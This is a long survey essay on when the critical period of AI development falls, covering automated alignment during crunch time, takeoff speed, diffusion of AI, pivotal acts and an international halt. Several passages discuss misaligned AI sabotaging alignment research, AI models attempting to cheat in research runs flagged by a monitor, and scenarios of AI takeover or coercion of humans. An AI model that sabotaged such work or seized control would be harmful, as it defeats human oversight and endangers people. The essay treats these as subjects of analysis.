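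Google DeepMind's plan focuses less on this phase. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says AI research could enter a feedback loop that would leave very little time to notice and fix problems, so AI might have to take on more of the safety work. The approach doesn't mainly aim to build an AI safety researcher, though developers could adapt it for that. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still describe that paper as the best account of their team's overall vision. The team now also works on aligning current Gemini models, partly in case near-future versions drive the automation of AI research.

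Anthropic gives the earliest date. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically speed it up, as soon as early 2027. By then, Anthropic expects to have met most of the goals it lists, which include stronger security, regular alignment audits and close monitoring of all its internal AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's current safety policy commits it to pursuing the relevant goals when its models reach the threshold for automated research. These goals would make crunch time safer, but they don't include reserving a share of AI labour for safety work.

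Cotra thinks this is where the plan is most likely to fail. None of the companies had said how much of their AI labour they would redirect to safety, and they would then be under tremendous pressure to stay ahead. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might put only 100 of them on safety. That could be more safety researchers than it had before, but still few given how fast everything else would be moving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, calling reliance on automated alignment "an irresponsible gamble", partly because the companies had published no detailed plans for it.

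In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent over the following week, but increased use on other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. OpenAI wasn't trying to move the computing power to safety research, so this isn't a test of Cotra's plan. It does suggest that restricting dangerous work won't be enough unless a company also decides how to use the freed computing power.

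Wiblin suggested that companies could sign a contract to use half their computing power for safety, so that none of them fell behind the others. Cotra thought this would probably raise antitrust problems. A government could require it instead, but regulators would need deep technical knowledge to decide what counted as safety research. Cotra would like companies to steadily increase the share of computing power they use for safety as AI improves, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes.

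### Whether AI can align its successors

The obvious objection is that developers would be asking an AI they don't trust to make the next AI trustworthy. As Wiblin put it, someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard would have to assume the AI was sabotaging any solution it proposed. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, call this an "ordering error", because developers need alignment before they can safely use AI to get it. Researchers at Anthropic have said that if their models turn out to be misaligned, the researchers will either lose the use of their best tools or trust them and let them sabotage the work unnoticed.

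Cotra agrees that misalignment is a huge obstacle, but doesn't think it is specific to alignment research. A misaligned AI that might want to threaten people with a bioweapon later would have a reason to do bad work on biodefence. It might even sabotage tools that help people think clearly, since clearer thinkers might notice that it was misaligned. If this argument is right, using AI only for "safer" problems doesn't avoid the difficulty.

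Cotra's plan assumes that people don't know whether the early systems are aligned, so they would need enough safeguards and checks to rely on the systems' work anyway. Checking everything would slow the research down, but the AI could get a chance to take over if people check too little. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early systems that aren't yet vastly smarter than people. If they can't, she hopes the news will spread widely enough to cause a slowdown, though people would then have to solve the problem without AI's help.

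That reply deals with deliberate sabotage, but honest mistakes could be just as serious. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI was safe even if no AI was plotting against them. Researchers can't measure the alignment of a very advanced AI directly, so they have to rely on indirect measures. Developers also train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

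In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. The results could then help automate the more conceptual work, which is harder to check.

Anthropic has tried the first step. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. According to Anthropic, the best one closed 65 per cent of the gap between the early version's alignment score and a perfect score, while the released version closed 72 per cent. Across the wider study of ten kinds of alignment failure, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research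 transcripts.

This is much better evidence than an earlier result from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In that study, Claude beat human researchers at finding ways for weak models to supervise stronger ones, but The Decoder reported that the winning method produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

Even the newer study covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. Some harder failures might appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. According to the study's discussion, alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. In a 12-month crunch time, that difference in speed could matter even if every AI involved was sincerely trying its best.

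## From first system to wide use

Crunch time could begin and end inside a few AI companies, before most people have used any of the systems involved. Other accounts of the critical period are about the use of AI. A "deployment period" might mean the time when developers decide whether to release the first dangerous systems, or the time AI takes to spread through the economy. A company could decide about release in weeks, while AI could take decades to spread.

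### Deciding whether to release

Holden Karnofsky, then helping to run Open Philanthropy, called the release decision the "deployment problem". His *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022) defined it as the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it will be or how close others are to deploying their own.

Karnofsky imagined a leading company, called Magma, that has good reason to think it could soon build AI able to transform the world. Magma might cause a catastrophe if it hurries, but if it waits, a less careful developer might cause one instead. His *Racing through a minefield* (2022) compares this to a race in which a single mine could endanger all the runners.

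Karnofsky didn't expect the market to solve the problem. Making an AI safe enough to sell could take much less work than making it safe enough to trust with real power, because an AI that developers have trained out of bad behaviour might only have learned to hide it. Even if proper safety took just 10 per cent more effort, he would still be nervous, since there could be many developers and some might not bother. In theory, a company should release a system when holding it back is riskier than releasing it, but it would have to estimate both risks from poor information and could easily convince itself that its own systems were safer than everyone else's.

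He also thought that once a company was confident in a system, it should deploy it urgently. Safe AI in wide use could find and patch security holes, and a misaligned AI would have a harder time making money or gaining allies if it had to compete with safe ones. These benefits depend on how quickly others adopt the safe systems. For example, a tool that patches power grids only helps once power companies install it.

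Karnofsky divided his scenario into three phases. The first comes before powerful, safe AI has given the world dramatic new capabilities, so the deployment problem starts well before AI has much effect on the economy. He warned that the boundaries between phases could be fuzzy.

### Measuring takeoff by economic output

In February 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that ignores individual systems and looks only at the world economy. As AI Impacts, a research group, reports it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. The growth rates are

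2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 19 per cent a year for the four-year doubling, and

2 − 1 = 100 per cent a year for the one-year doubling.

At 3 per cent a year, which is roughly normal for the world economy, output takes about 23 years to double.

The word "complete" matters because the condition only rules anything out if the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. As long as output never shrinks, any year in which it doubles is also the last year of a four-year interval in which it at least doubles.

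A slow takeoff in this sense could still be very fast. Christiano expected the move from AI that made the economy grow by 50 per cent a year to AI that made it grow by 100 per cent to take years, rather than months or decades, which is Bostrom's "moderate" speed. He thought governments would have some time to understand what was happening and respond, but could still easily get it wrong.

He mainly wanted to settle what the world would look like before the most powerful systems arrived. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI has already changed almost everything by then, while in a fast one, life looks fairly normal until some developer suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. Someone who expects a slow takeoff may therefore think the critical period starts earlier, because the big changes come sooner.

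The historical record mostly supports Christiano's view. AI Impacts looked for doublings of output that were not preceded by a doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that long ago are very rough, though, and none of the later doublings involved a technology that could do research.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, points out that AI could improve gradually and still show up suddenly in the economic statistics, because the part of the economy that AI drives starts so small. One reply to the post tests this with a simple case. Suppose AI can do anything people can do, AI output triples every year, and human output stays at 1:

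| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2 per cent |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7 per cent |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 50 per cent |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 100 per cent |

Output almost doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. This takeoff therefore barely counts as slow, even though annual growth rises from 7 per cent to 100 per cent in three years. If AI output grew fivefold each year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only a third of human output. Total output would have grown by only about a third in the four years before that, plus ordinary growth, so the takeoff would count as fast.

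Economic output could also be a poor warning sign. A new technology can reduce output at first, while companies reorganise around it. Christiano's definition works well for comparing forecasts about the economy, but if AI became able to overpower people while the economy was still growing at 5 per cent a year, neither doubling would happen in time to warn them.

### Why diffusion might take decades

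Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", expect the economic transformation to take decades. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that people who worry about AGI often confuse a system's capability with its power, which depends heavily on where people let it work and what they let it control. When a company releases a system, nobody can know whether it will transform the economy, so people could only decide in retrospect that it was AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea of a critical point in AI development after which people can no longer stay in control.

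Electrification is a well-known precedent for a long delay between a technology's first systems and its wide use. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw no large gains in productivity until the 1920s. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else where it was. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which also meant changing how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to work this out by trial and error.

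*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robots and self-driving cars, gives more recent examples. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where small Starship robots delivered lunch. They worked fine, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since become far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere, although Lee doesn't think they needed any major technical breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held them back. Waymo now has working self-driving technology, but Lee expects it to need years more to build enough cars and get permission to run them.

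Unlike an electric motor, however, a sufficiently capable AI could speed up its own adoption by planning the new factory layout, writing the software that connects it to a company's old systems and training the staff. This makes electrification a weaker precedent for AI than for most technologies, especially for office work, where a company may need little more than a subscription. This argument is less convincing for sidewalk robots and taxis, because better planning doesn't make a regulator work faster or a motor last longer.

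AI can also affect people who never adopted it. Hugging Face didn't have to install OpenAI's model for the model to hack it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a critical point depends on people keeping control over what AI can reach, and Kokotajlo and others think people might lose that control.

### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect much faster change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI will more likely than not drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow down. The ten years start when AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. They expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and possibly within one.

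MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. When they wrote, the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount needed to run a system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends let companies run about 25 times as many equally capable systems each year as the year before. This has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small part of it, but once AI contributes as much as people do, nearly all further growth comes from AI.

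More effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year:

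5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million.

They also suppose that delays from slow experiments and scarce equipment raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario still provides about a thousand times more effort than required.

The adjustment for experiments is the weakest step. If a drug trial takes five years, a thousand times more thinking may not shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that they are claiming an average across all fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for no progress in medicine. That may be right, but a century of progress in mathematics and computer science would change most people's lives much less than the last century did.

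MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is also about inventing things, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is about using them. Both could be true for a while if laboratories invented things faster than hospitals and factories adopted them. The views conflict more directly over what MacAskill and Moorhouse call the industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that make more robots, and output doubles every few years or even months. They accept that this would start gradually, since people would have to help build the first capable robots.

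Neither pair believes in a single decisive moment. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep adapting as AI spreads. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a quick succession of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, automated armies and the rights of digital beings. They ask readers to imagine the last hundred years compressed into ten. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. AI advisers might help, but people would still think at the same speed.

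### What AI researchers expect

A large survey of AI researchers seems to support a very long gap between ability and use. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50 per cent chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2116.

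Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69 years between these dates are not an estimate of how long AI would take to spread. The second question was about when machines could be built to do every job better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone used them. Sarma and colleagues come close to reading the gap as time for adoption when they write that the later estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability.

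The two questions therefore describe nearly the same event. A job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come very close. Respondents who treated the questions this way would have given similar dates for both, so the gap may come entirely from the wording. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. They also found gaps of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it wasn't an accident of one survey.

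Each person also answered only some of the questions, so 1,714 people gave dates for tasks and 774 gave dates for occupations. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The second group first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job might well lead people to give later dates, but the survey didn't test this separately.

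The survey did test another kind of wording, asking half the respondents for the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance and the others for the chance by fixed years, such as 20 years ahead. For tasks, the first method put the 50 per cent date 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. This can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because Grace and colleagues used both methods for both questions, but it shows that a change in wording can move a date by nearly two decades.

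Another question in the survey comes closer to measuring a lag. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically after machines could do every task. The median answers were 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. So the typical respondent expected a gap of between two and thirty years, although this question, too, was about progress rather than adoption.

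All these answers are three years old. The 2047 date had been 2060 in the previous year's survey, so researchers might give quite different dates today.

### Systems the public can't use

A company may also keep its best system to itself, so that the most capable AI is not yet in public use. Some delay is unavoidable because a developer has to finish training and testing a model before customers can use it. A company might also give a few outside organisations early access, so an "unreleased" model may still be available outside the company.

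Suppose an unreleased model proved a famous mathematical conjecture. The proof would show that an AI could do important work before the public had access to it, but not how long the gap would last. To measure that, someone would have to record when a public model first did the same work.

A long gap could mislead anyone watching the economy for signs of takeoff. If a company improved its systems steadily for two years and then released the best one, the economic effects could look sudden even though the progress had been gradual. Companies have reasons to release sooner, since they need income to pay for chips and a rival might release first. Those reasons are weaker if the system is worth more as an AI researcher than as a product.

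### When AI could do without people

Cotra's "self-sufficient AI" is a much later milestone. It means AI systems that control enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to keep growing in number if every human died. She thinks AI would need this before it could drive humanity extinct and survive without us. In *AI 2027*, the AIs wait until roughly the same point before they attack.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it arriving within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

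Cotra and Lee's disagreement is partly about why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right amount of force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wore out every week wouldn't be worth buying, however intelligent it was.

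The timeline also depends on how many robots are needed. Cotra mentioned production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year and asked Lee to imagine output doubling annually. At that rate, factories would have made a million robots after seven years, ten million after ten, 100 million after fourteen and a billion after seventeen. If a few million robots are enough, Cotra's ten years are possible. Lee talks about 100 million or a billion, and expects reaching that number to take 10 to 20 years from a working prototype, which he doesn't think anyone has. The doubling calculation also assumes that no robots break, which Lee certainly wouldn't accept.

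Another obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings stop which machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, since chip production is already a bottleneck, and that a more intelligent AI could learn the rest by experimenting. The financial argument is convincing for chip factories but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them, for which she relies on general-purpose robots.

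Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

They agree on much of what to watch, including the number, cost and reliability of humanoid robots. Lee considers humanoids the best warning sign. He expects companies to keep using cheaper, specialised machines for 95 or 99 per cent of a job and paying a person to do the rest. He thinks someone would still have to be at a mine in Chile, for example, when a machine got stuck, and that there would be far more than a few thousand such workers worldwide.

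Cotra would like researchers to directly track how many people AI depends on. She guesses the number is currently in the tens of millions. Full self-sufficiency would bring it to zero, but she thinks the danger could come earlier, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce them or find enough volunteers.

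## Until no one can build a catastrophic AI

Most of the periods described so far end when AI reaches some level of ability or use. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, the critical period is instead the acute risk period, which ends when nobody is in a position to build an AI that destroys civilisation. AI might be superintelligent by then or no better than it is now.

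### Working backwards from a good future

MIRI (2017) explained the idea in a fundraising appeal by imagining that the long-run future had gone well and asking what had most likely happened first. Nobody can yet say with much confidence what a good long-run future looks like, so people would have needed a stable period to work it out. They might have used that time to improve their judgement, or to learn how to align fully autonomous AI.

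MIRI expected that people who made irreversible decisions about the long-term future under strong time pressure would get them catastrophically wrong. AGI would create that pressure if it carried a significant chance of catastrophe over the next few decades. People would therefore have to remove the danger before making those decisions.

To remove it, they would need some new technology. MIRI thought the most likely way to get one in time was to have AGI carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. The AGI should have only the abilities those tasks required, because every extra ability would make it harder to align. Its developers would need to understand how it solved problems, and they would need a big enough lead over their rivals to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI didn't believe any existing project met all its conditions.

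A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, corrected two misreadings. At least two people had taken the list of steps for MIRI's own plan, but it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and MIRI wasn't trying to develop AGI. At least two others had read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI wanted developers to do as little alignment work as possible, when it wanted as much alignment work as possible on a system with as few abilities as possible.

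MIRI named an event that ends the period but no clear event that starts it. Some safety researchers define the acute risk period more broadly, as the whole time when it is possible to destroy civilisation, including by nuclear war. It ends when people have spread so far across the stars that no single act could kill everyone. Under that definition, the period could outlast the danger from AI by centuries.

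### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, popularised the term "pivotal act" for an action that could end the period. In his 2015 definition, "pivotal" covered any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, including a disaster. Since late 2021, the definition has covered only events that secure a win or make one far more likely.

Yudkowsky chose such a demanding definition because he expected people to stretch the term. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher might apply to study how self-driving lorries affect unemployment, because they know they can finish a paper on it. They could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but lorry drivers' jobs are only one of a great many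 influences on whether countries get along.

One of his examples of an act that does count is using an AI to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies could do a century of research in less than four days. They would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail, so the world wouldn't be safe yet. But they would have practically unlimited time to check their work instead of racing everyone else. A pivotal act can therefore come before the end of the acute risk period, although most of the acts people discuss are meant to end it directly.

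Yudkowsky also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces represent superintelligences, and only the red ones are good. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 to 90 per cent red would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slowed the dealing by 1 per cent would hardly matter.

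*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes the use of the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reader replied that such a delay can count as a pivotal act if someone has a way to use it. For example, six years is enough if a second plan is sure to succeed provided humanity survives that long after AGI. Without a second plan, even a delay of decades might only postpone the catastrophe.

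### How long the leader would have

The pivotal-act window is a shorter period within the acute risk period. It begins when the leading project can perform a pivotal act and ends when others can build a catastrophic system.

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do it too. He argued that chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups can build a system of any given ability. Even if all the big developers held back together, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

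Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He didn't advocate this. He chose it because it was a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be, and because he thought every real candidate was politically unthinkable. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky contrasts this example with having GPT-4 improve public debate on Twitter. He says that might be nice, but it wouldn't stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source group from doing so after a year. He concluded that no act is both weak enough for an AI to do safely and strong enough to help.

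Yudkowsky's two years start when the leader could destroy the world, which isn't the same as when it could safely save it. Before it can perform a pivotal act, the leader also has to make its AI trustworthy enough to use. So, roughly,

window = lead over rivals − time needed to make the AI safe enough.

A developer that had a two-year lead and needed 18 months for safety work would have a six-month window. But MIRI wrote in 2017 that most approaches to AGI would probably need "long, multi-year delays" before anyone could align them. If so, rivals would usually catch up before the window opened. Because a developer can't count on making up the time later, MIRI wanted researchers to choose approaches that were easy to understand and align from the beginning.

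The acute risk period could last months or decades. It would be short if the first developer able to cause a catastrophe performed a pivotal act soon after gaining that ability, or if someone caused the catastrophe. It would be long if governments held back AI development without removing people's ability to restart it.

A longer period can be less dangerous than a shorter one. In a race with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk over two years is 36 per cent. If tight controls kept the chance to 1 per cent a year, the total risk over thirty years would be about 26 per cent. People who want to shorten the acute risk period and those who want to hold AI back for decades may both be trying to reduce the same risk.

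### The longer time of perils

The philosopher Toby Ord describes a much longer period in *The Precipice* (2020). It began with the first atomic bomb, when people first became a greater threat to their own survival than nature was. Ord's best guess is that the risk of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse was about one in a hundred in the twentieth century and is about one in six this century.

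Ord doesn't think a period like this can last more than a few centuries, because humanity couldn't survive it for long. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have about a 40 per cent chance of lasting five centuries and a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten. The period ends when people reduce the risk to a sustainable level or destroy themselves, and Ord thinks they will probably reduce the risk.

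Ord's period covers nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered diseases as well as AI, so the acute risk period in MIRI's narrower sense could end while Ord's continued. For example, destroying every AI chip in the world would still leave American and Russian missiles on hair-trigger alert.

The astronomer Carl Sagan called this kind of period the "time of perils". In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether it will end. Many people who think the risk of extinction is high also think that reducing it is astronomically more valuable than, for example, reducing poverty. Thorstad argues that the first belief usually undermines the second.

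In his simplest model, every century that people survive has the same value, and the risk of extinction in each century is *r*. The expected value of the future, measured in centuries, is

(1 − *r*) / *r*.

If *r*, the risk of extinction in each century, is 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries, because even if humanity survives this century, it will probably die out soon afterwards. An action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, is worth a tenth of a century.

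The time of perils changes this. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a much lower level, *q*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth about

*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × (1 − *q*) / *q*

centuries, plus a small amount that is never more than *f*. Thorstad calculates what happens when *r* is 20 per cent and *f* is a tenth:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
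|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, who should try hard to survive until Monday. If the person faced the same odds every day for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time they had.

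Thorstad doesn't see much reason to expect such a large drop in risk. If new technology has made this century dangerous, newer technology could make later centuries worse. Sagan and Ord hope that people will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they give too few details. For example, a united world government would care about everyone instead of one country's citizens. But the number of people at stake would rise only 20-fold for a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and less than sevenfold for China or India. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by far more than that.

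Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. MIRI's 2017 account comes close to this, so his objection doesn't refute it. An AI powerful enough to wipe out people even on other planets might, if it were aligned, be powerful enough to protect them from most other dangers. But the objection does show that, to justify the astronomical values, such an AI would have to keep people safe for much longer than a few decades, and not only from AI.

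### One act or many

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs to change course, but thinks it is a bad idea for any one organisation to try to do it alone. If a company planned to burn everyone else's chips, its rivals would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and they would hurry to carry out their own version first. The company would also have to hire people who were willing to break property laws and cross borders. Its chief executive might reasonably worry that one of them would decide the greater good required something else and steal a copy of the AI.

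Critch would prefer a "pivotal process", in which many companies and governments each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet combined with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one organisation built it all, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the devices and installed them in their own territories. The process could happen piece by piece, without alarming everyone at once. Critch claims that trying this would be safer and more practical than a pivotal act, but he doesn't predict that people will manage the coordination.

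Yudkowsky replied under the post that the proposal sounded less scary only because it was vaguer. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He had talked about burning GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening any such plan would be.

Other readers raised practical problems. A system complicated enough to recognise a rogue AI might be complicated enough for that AI to hack. A false alarm could mean using something like a missile against a computer in China or Russia. Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would work, because he was interested in how people might create one. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it means the example doesn't show that a process could avoid the force that makes pivotal acts frightening. Critch's point about rivals is stronger.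 A company that announced plans for a pivotal act would give its competitors a reason to speed up, which would shorten its own lead and therefore its window.

Another objection is that the concept divides actions too sharply into those that save the world and those that don't. One researcher, commenting on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, called this "an artificial and confusing discontinuity" and compared AI to a nuclear power station. A police raid on the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but engineers make reactors safe by adding many layers of protection and stopping failures from spreading. AI might also become safer gradually, without any single event that anyone recognised as decisive. This could happen if, for example, developers found that aligned systems also performed and sold better.

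A supporter of pivotal acts answered that general rules about complex systems are very weak evidence about AGI, which is new. He said such rules couldn't show whether this was the rare case where a dramatic action was necessary. He expected AGI to destroy the world by default and saw no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without some major, deliberate action. The first researcher accepted that commercial incentives alone wouldn't be enough.

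The post's writer and the critic were closer on what any plan has to include. The writer suspected that many vaguely helpful plans, even combined, wouldn't get people out of the acute risk period, and the critic agreed that it was worth asking where a plan was supposed to end. But if the risk falls gradually, no obvious event ends the period. Someone who holds that view would have to choose a level of risk that counts as safe, as Ord does when he says the risk must become sustainable.

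A pivotal act might also give humanity less time than its supporters hope. One forum writer imagines an AI that shuts down every competing project, with the United Nations Security Council's approval. Even then, pressures inside the remaining project force people to choose quickly what goals to give a far more powerful AI. They put the choice to a global vote. One of the options contains a mistake that nobody notices in time, and if that option wins, humanity contentedly dies out over a few dozen generations.

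Another researcher at first objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time is by definition not pivotal. But Yudkowsky's definition also includes acts that greatly increase the chance of success, and shutting down the competition might do that even if little time remained. People may not be able to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal. The story is also a problem for MIRI's two-step account, because the acute danger from rivals would end but the calm, stable period would never arrive.

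### A halt that could last decades

In 2017 MIRI pictured a careful developer using its lead in AGI to end the danger. By 2023 MIRI had become more hopeful that governments might act and had made policy one of its main aims. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that the speed of takeoff doesn't matter much to the outcome, because AI only has to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people.

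Speed affects how soon people have to act. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could improve smoothly for years and then suddenly become far more capable. In a nuclear reaction, adding a little uranium can raise the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces from just below one to just above one, and the reaction then grows rapidly instead of dying out. Human brains may have crossed a similar threshold, since they are mostly larger versions of chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Nobody knows whether AI has such a threshold or how close it is. A government that waited until AI was slightly better than people at everything might have almost no time left to act.

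In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's governance researchers describe what stopping would involve. The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general AI, while people could keep using existing systems. The halt could last for decades. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments would also need time to deal with problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

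The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise let people build dangerous AI with less computing power. Such improvements have been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. The agreement would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, the limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection, and eventually people could build dangerous AI on ordinary home computers.

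Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse were in place. Development would then continue in a single project under global monitoring. Until then, the acute risk period would continue because a country could still cheat or leave, though MIRI hopes the risk would be much lower. The proposal is closer to Critch's process than to Yudkowsky's act because many governments would share the work. But its answer to Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse is sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures.

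### Would three years make a difference?

MIRI's claim that speed doesn't matter led to a long argument in 2025 with other people who worry about AI takeover. MIRI had written that once AI can do something at all, it very soon does it vastly better than any person. Critics pointed out that this was false for chess, essay writing and programming, where AI had spent years at levels that people could match. A defender of MIRI's case admitted the wording was exaggerated, but asked whether three years of AI at close to human level would change the conclusion.

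One critic said it would, and that AI takeover seemed about three times less likely in that case. People would have lived with near-human systems for several years before far more powerful AI arrived, the critic argued. AI company staff, at least, would know what was happening, and researchers could study the systems and use them for safety work, as in Cotra's plan for crunch time. Another critic thought even six months to a year with AI that was very helpful for safety research could matter.

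MIRI's side answered that people who plan to make the most of such a window are too confident about what it will look like. AI might be no more useful for safety work than for making AI more capable, and there might be just as much safety work to do.

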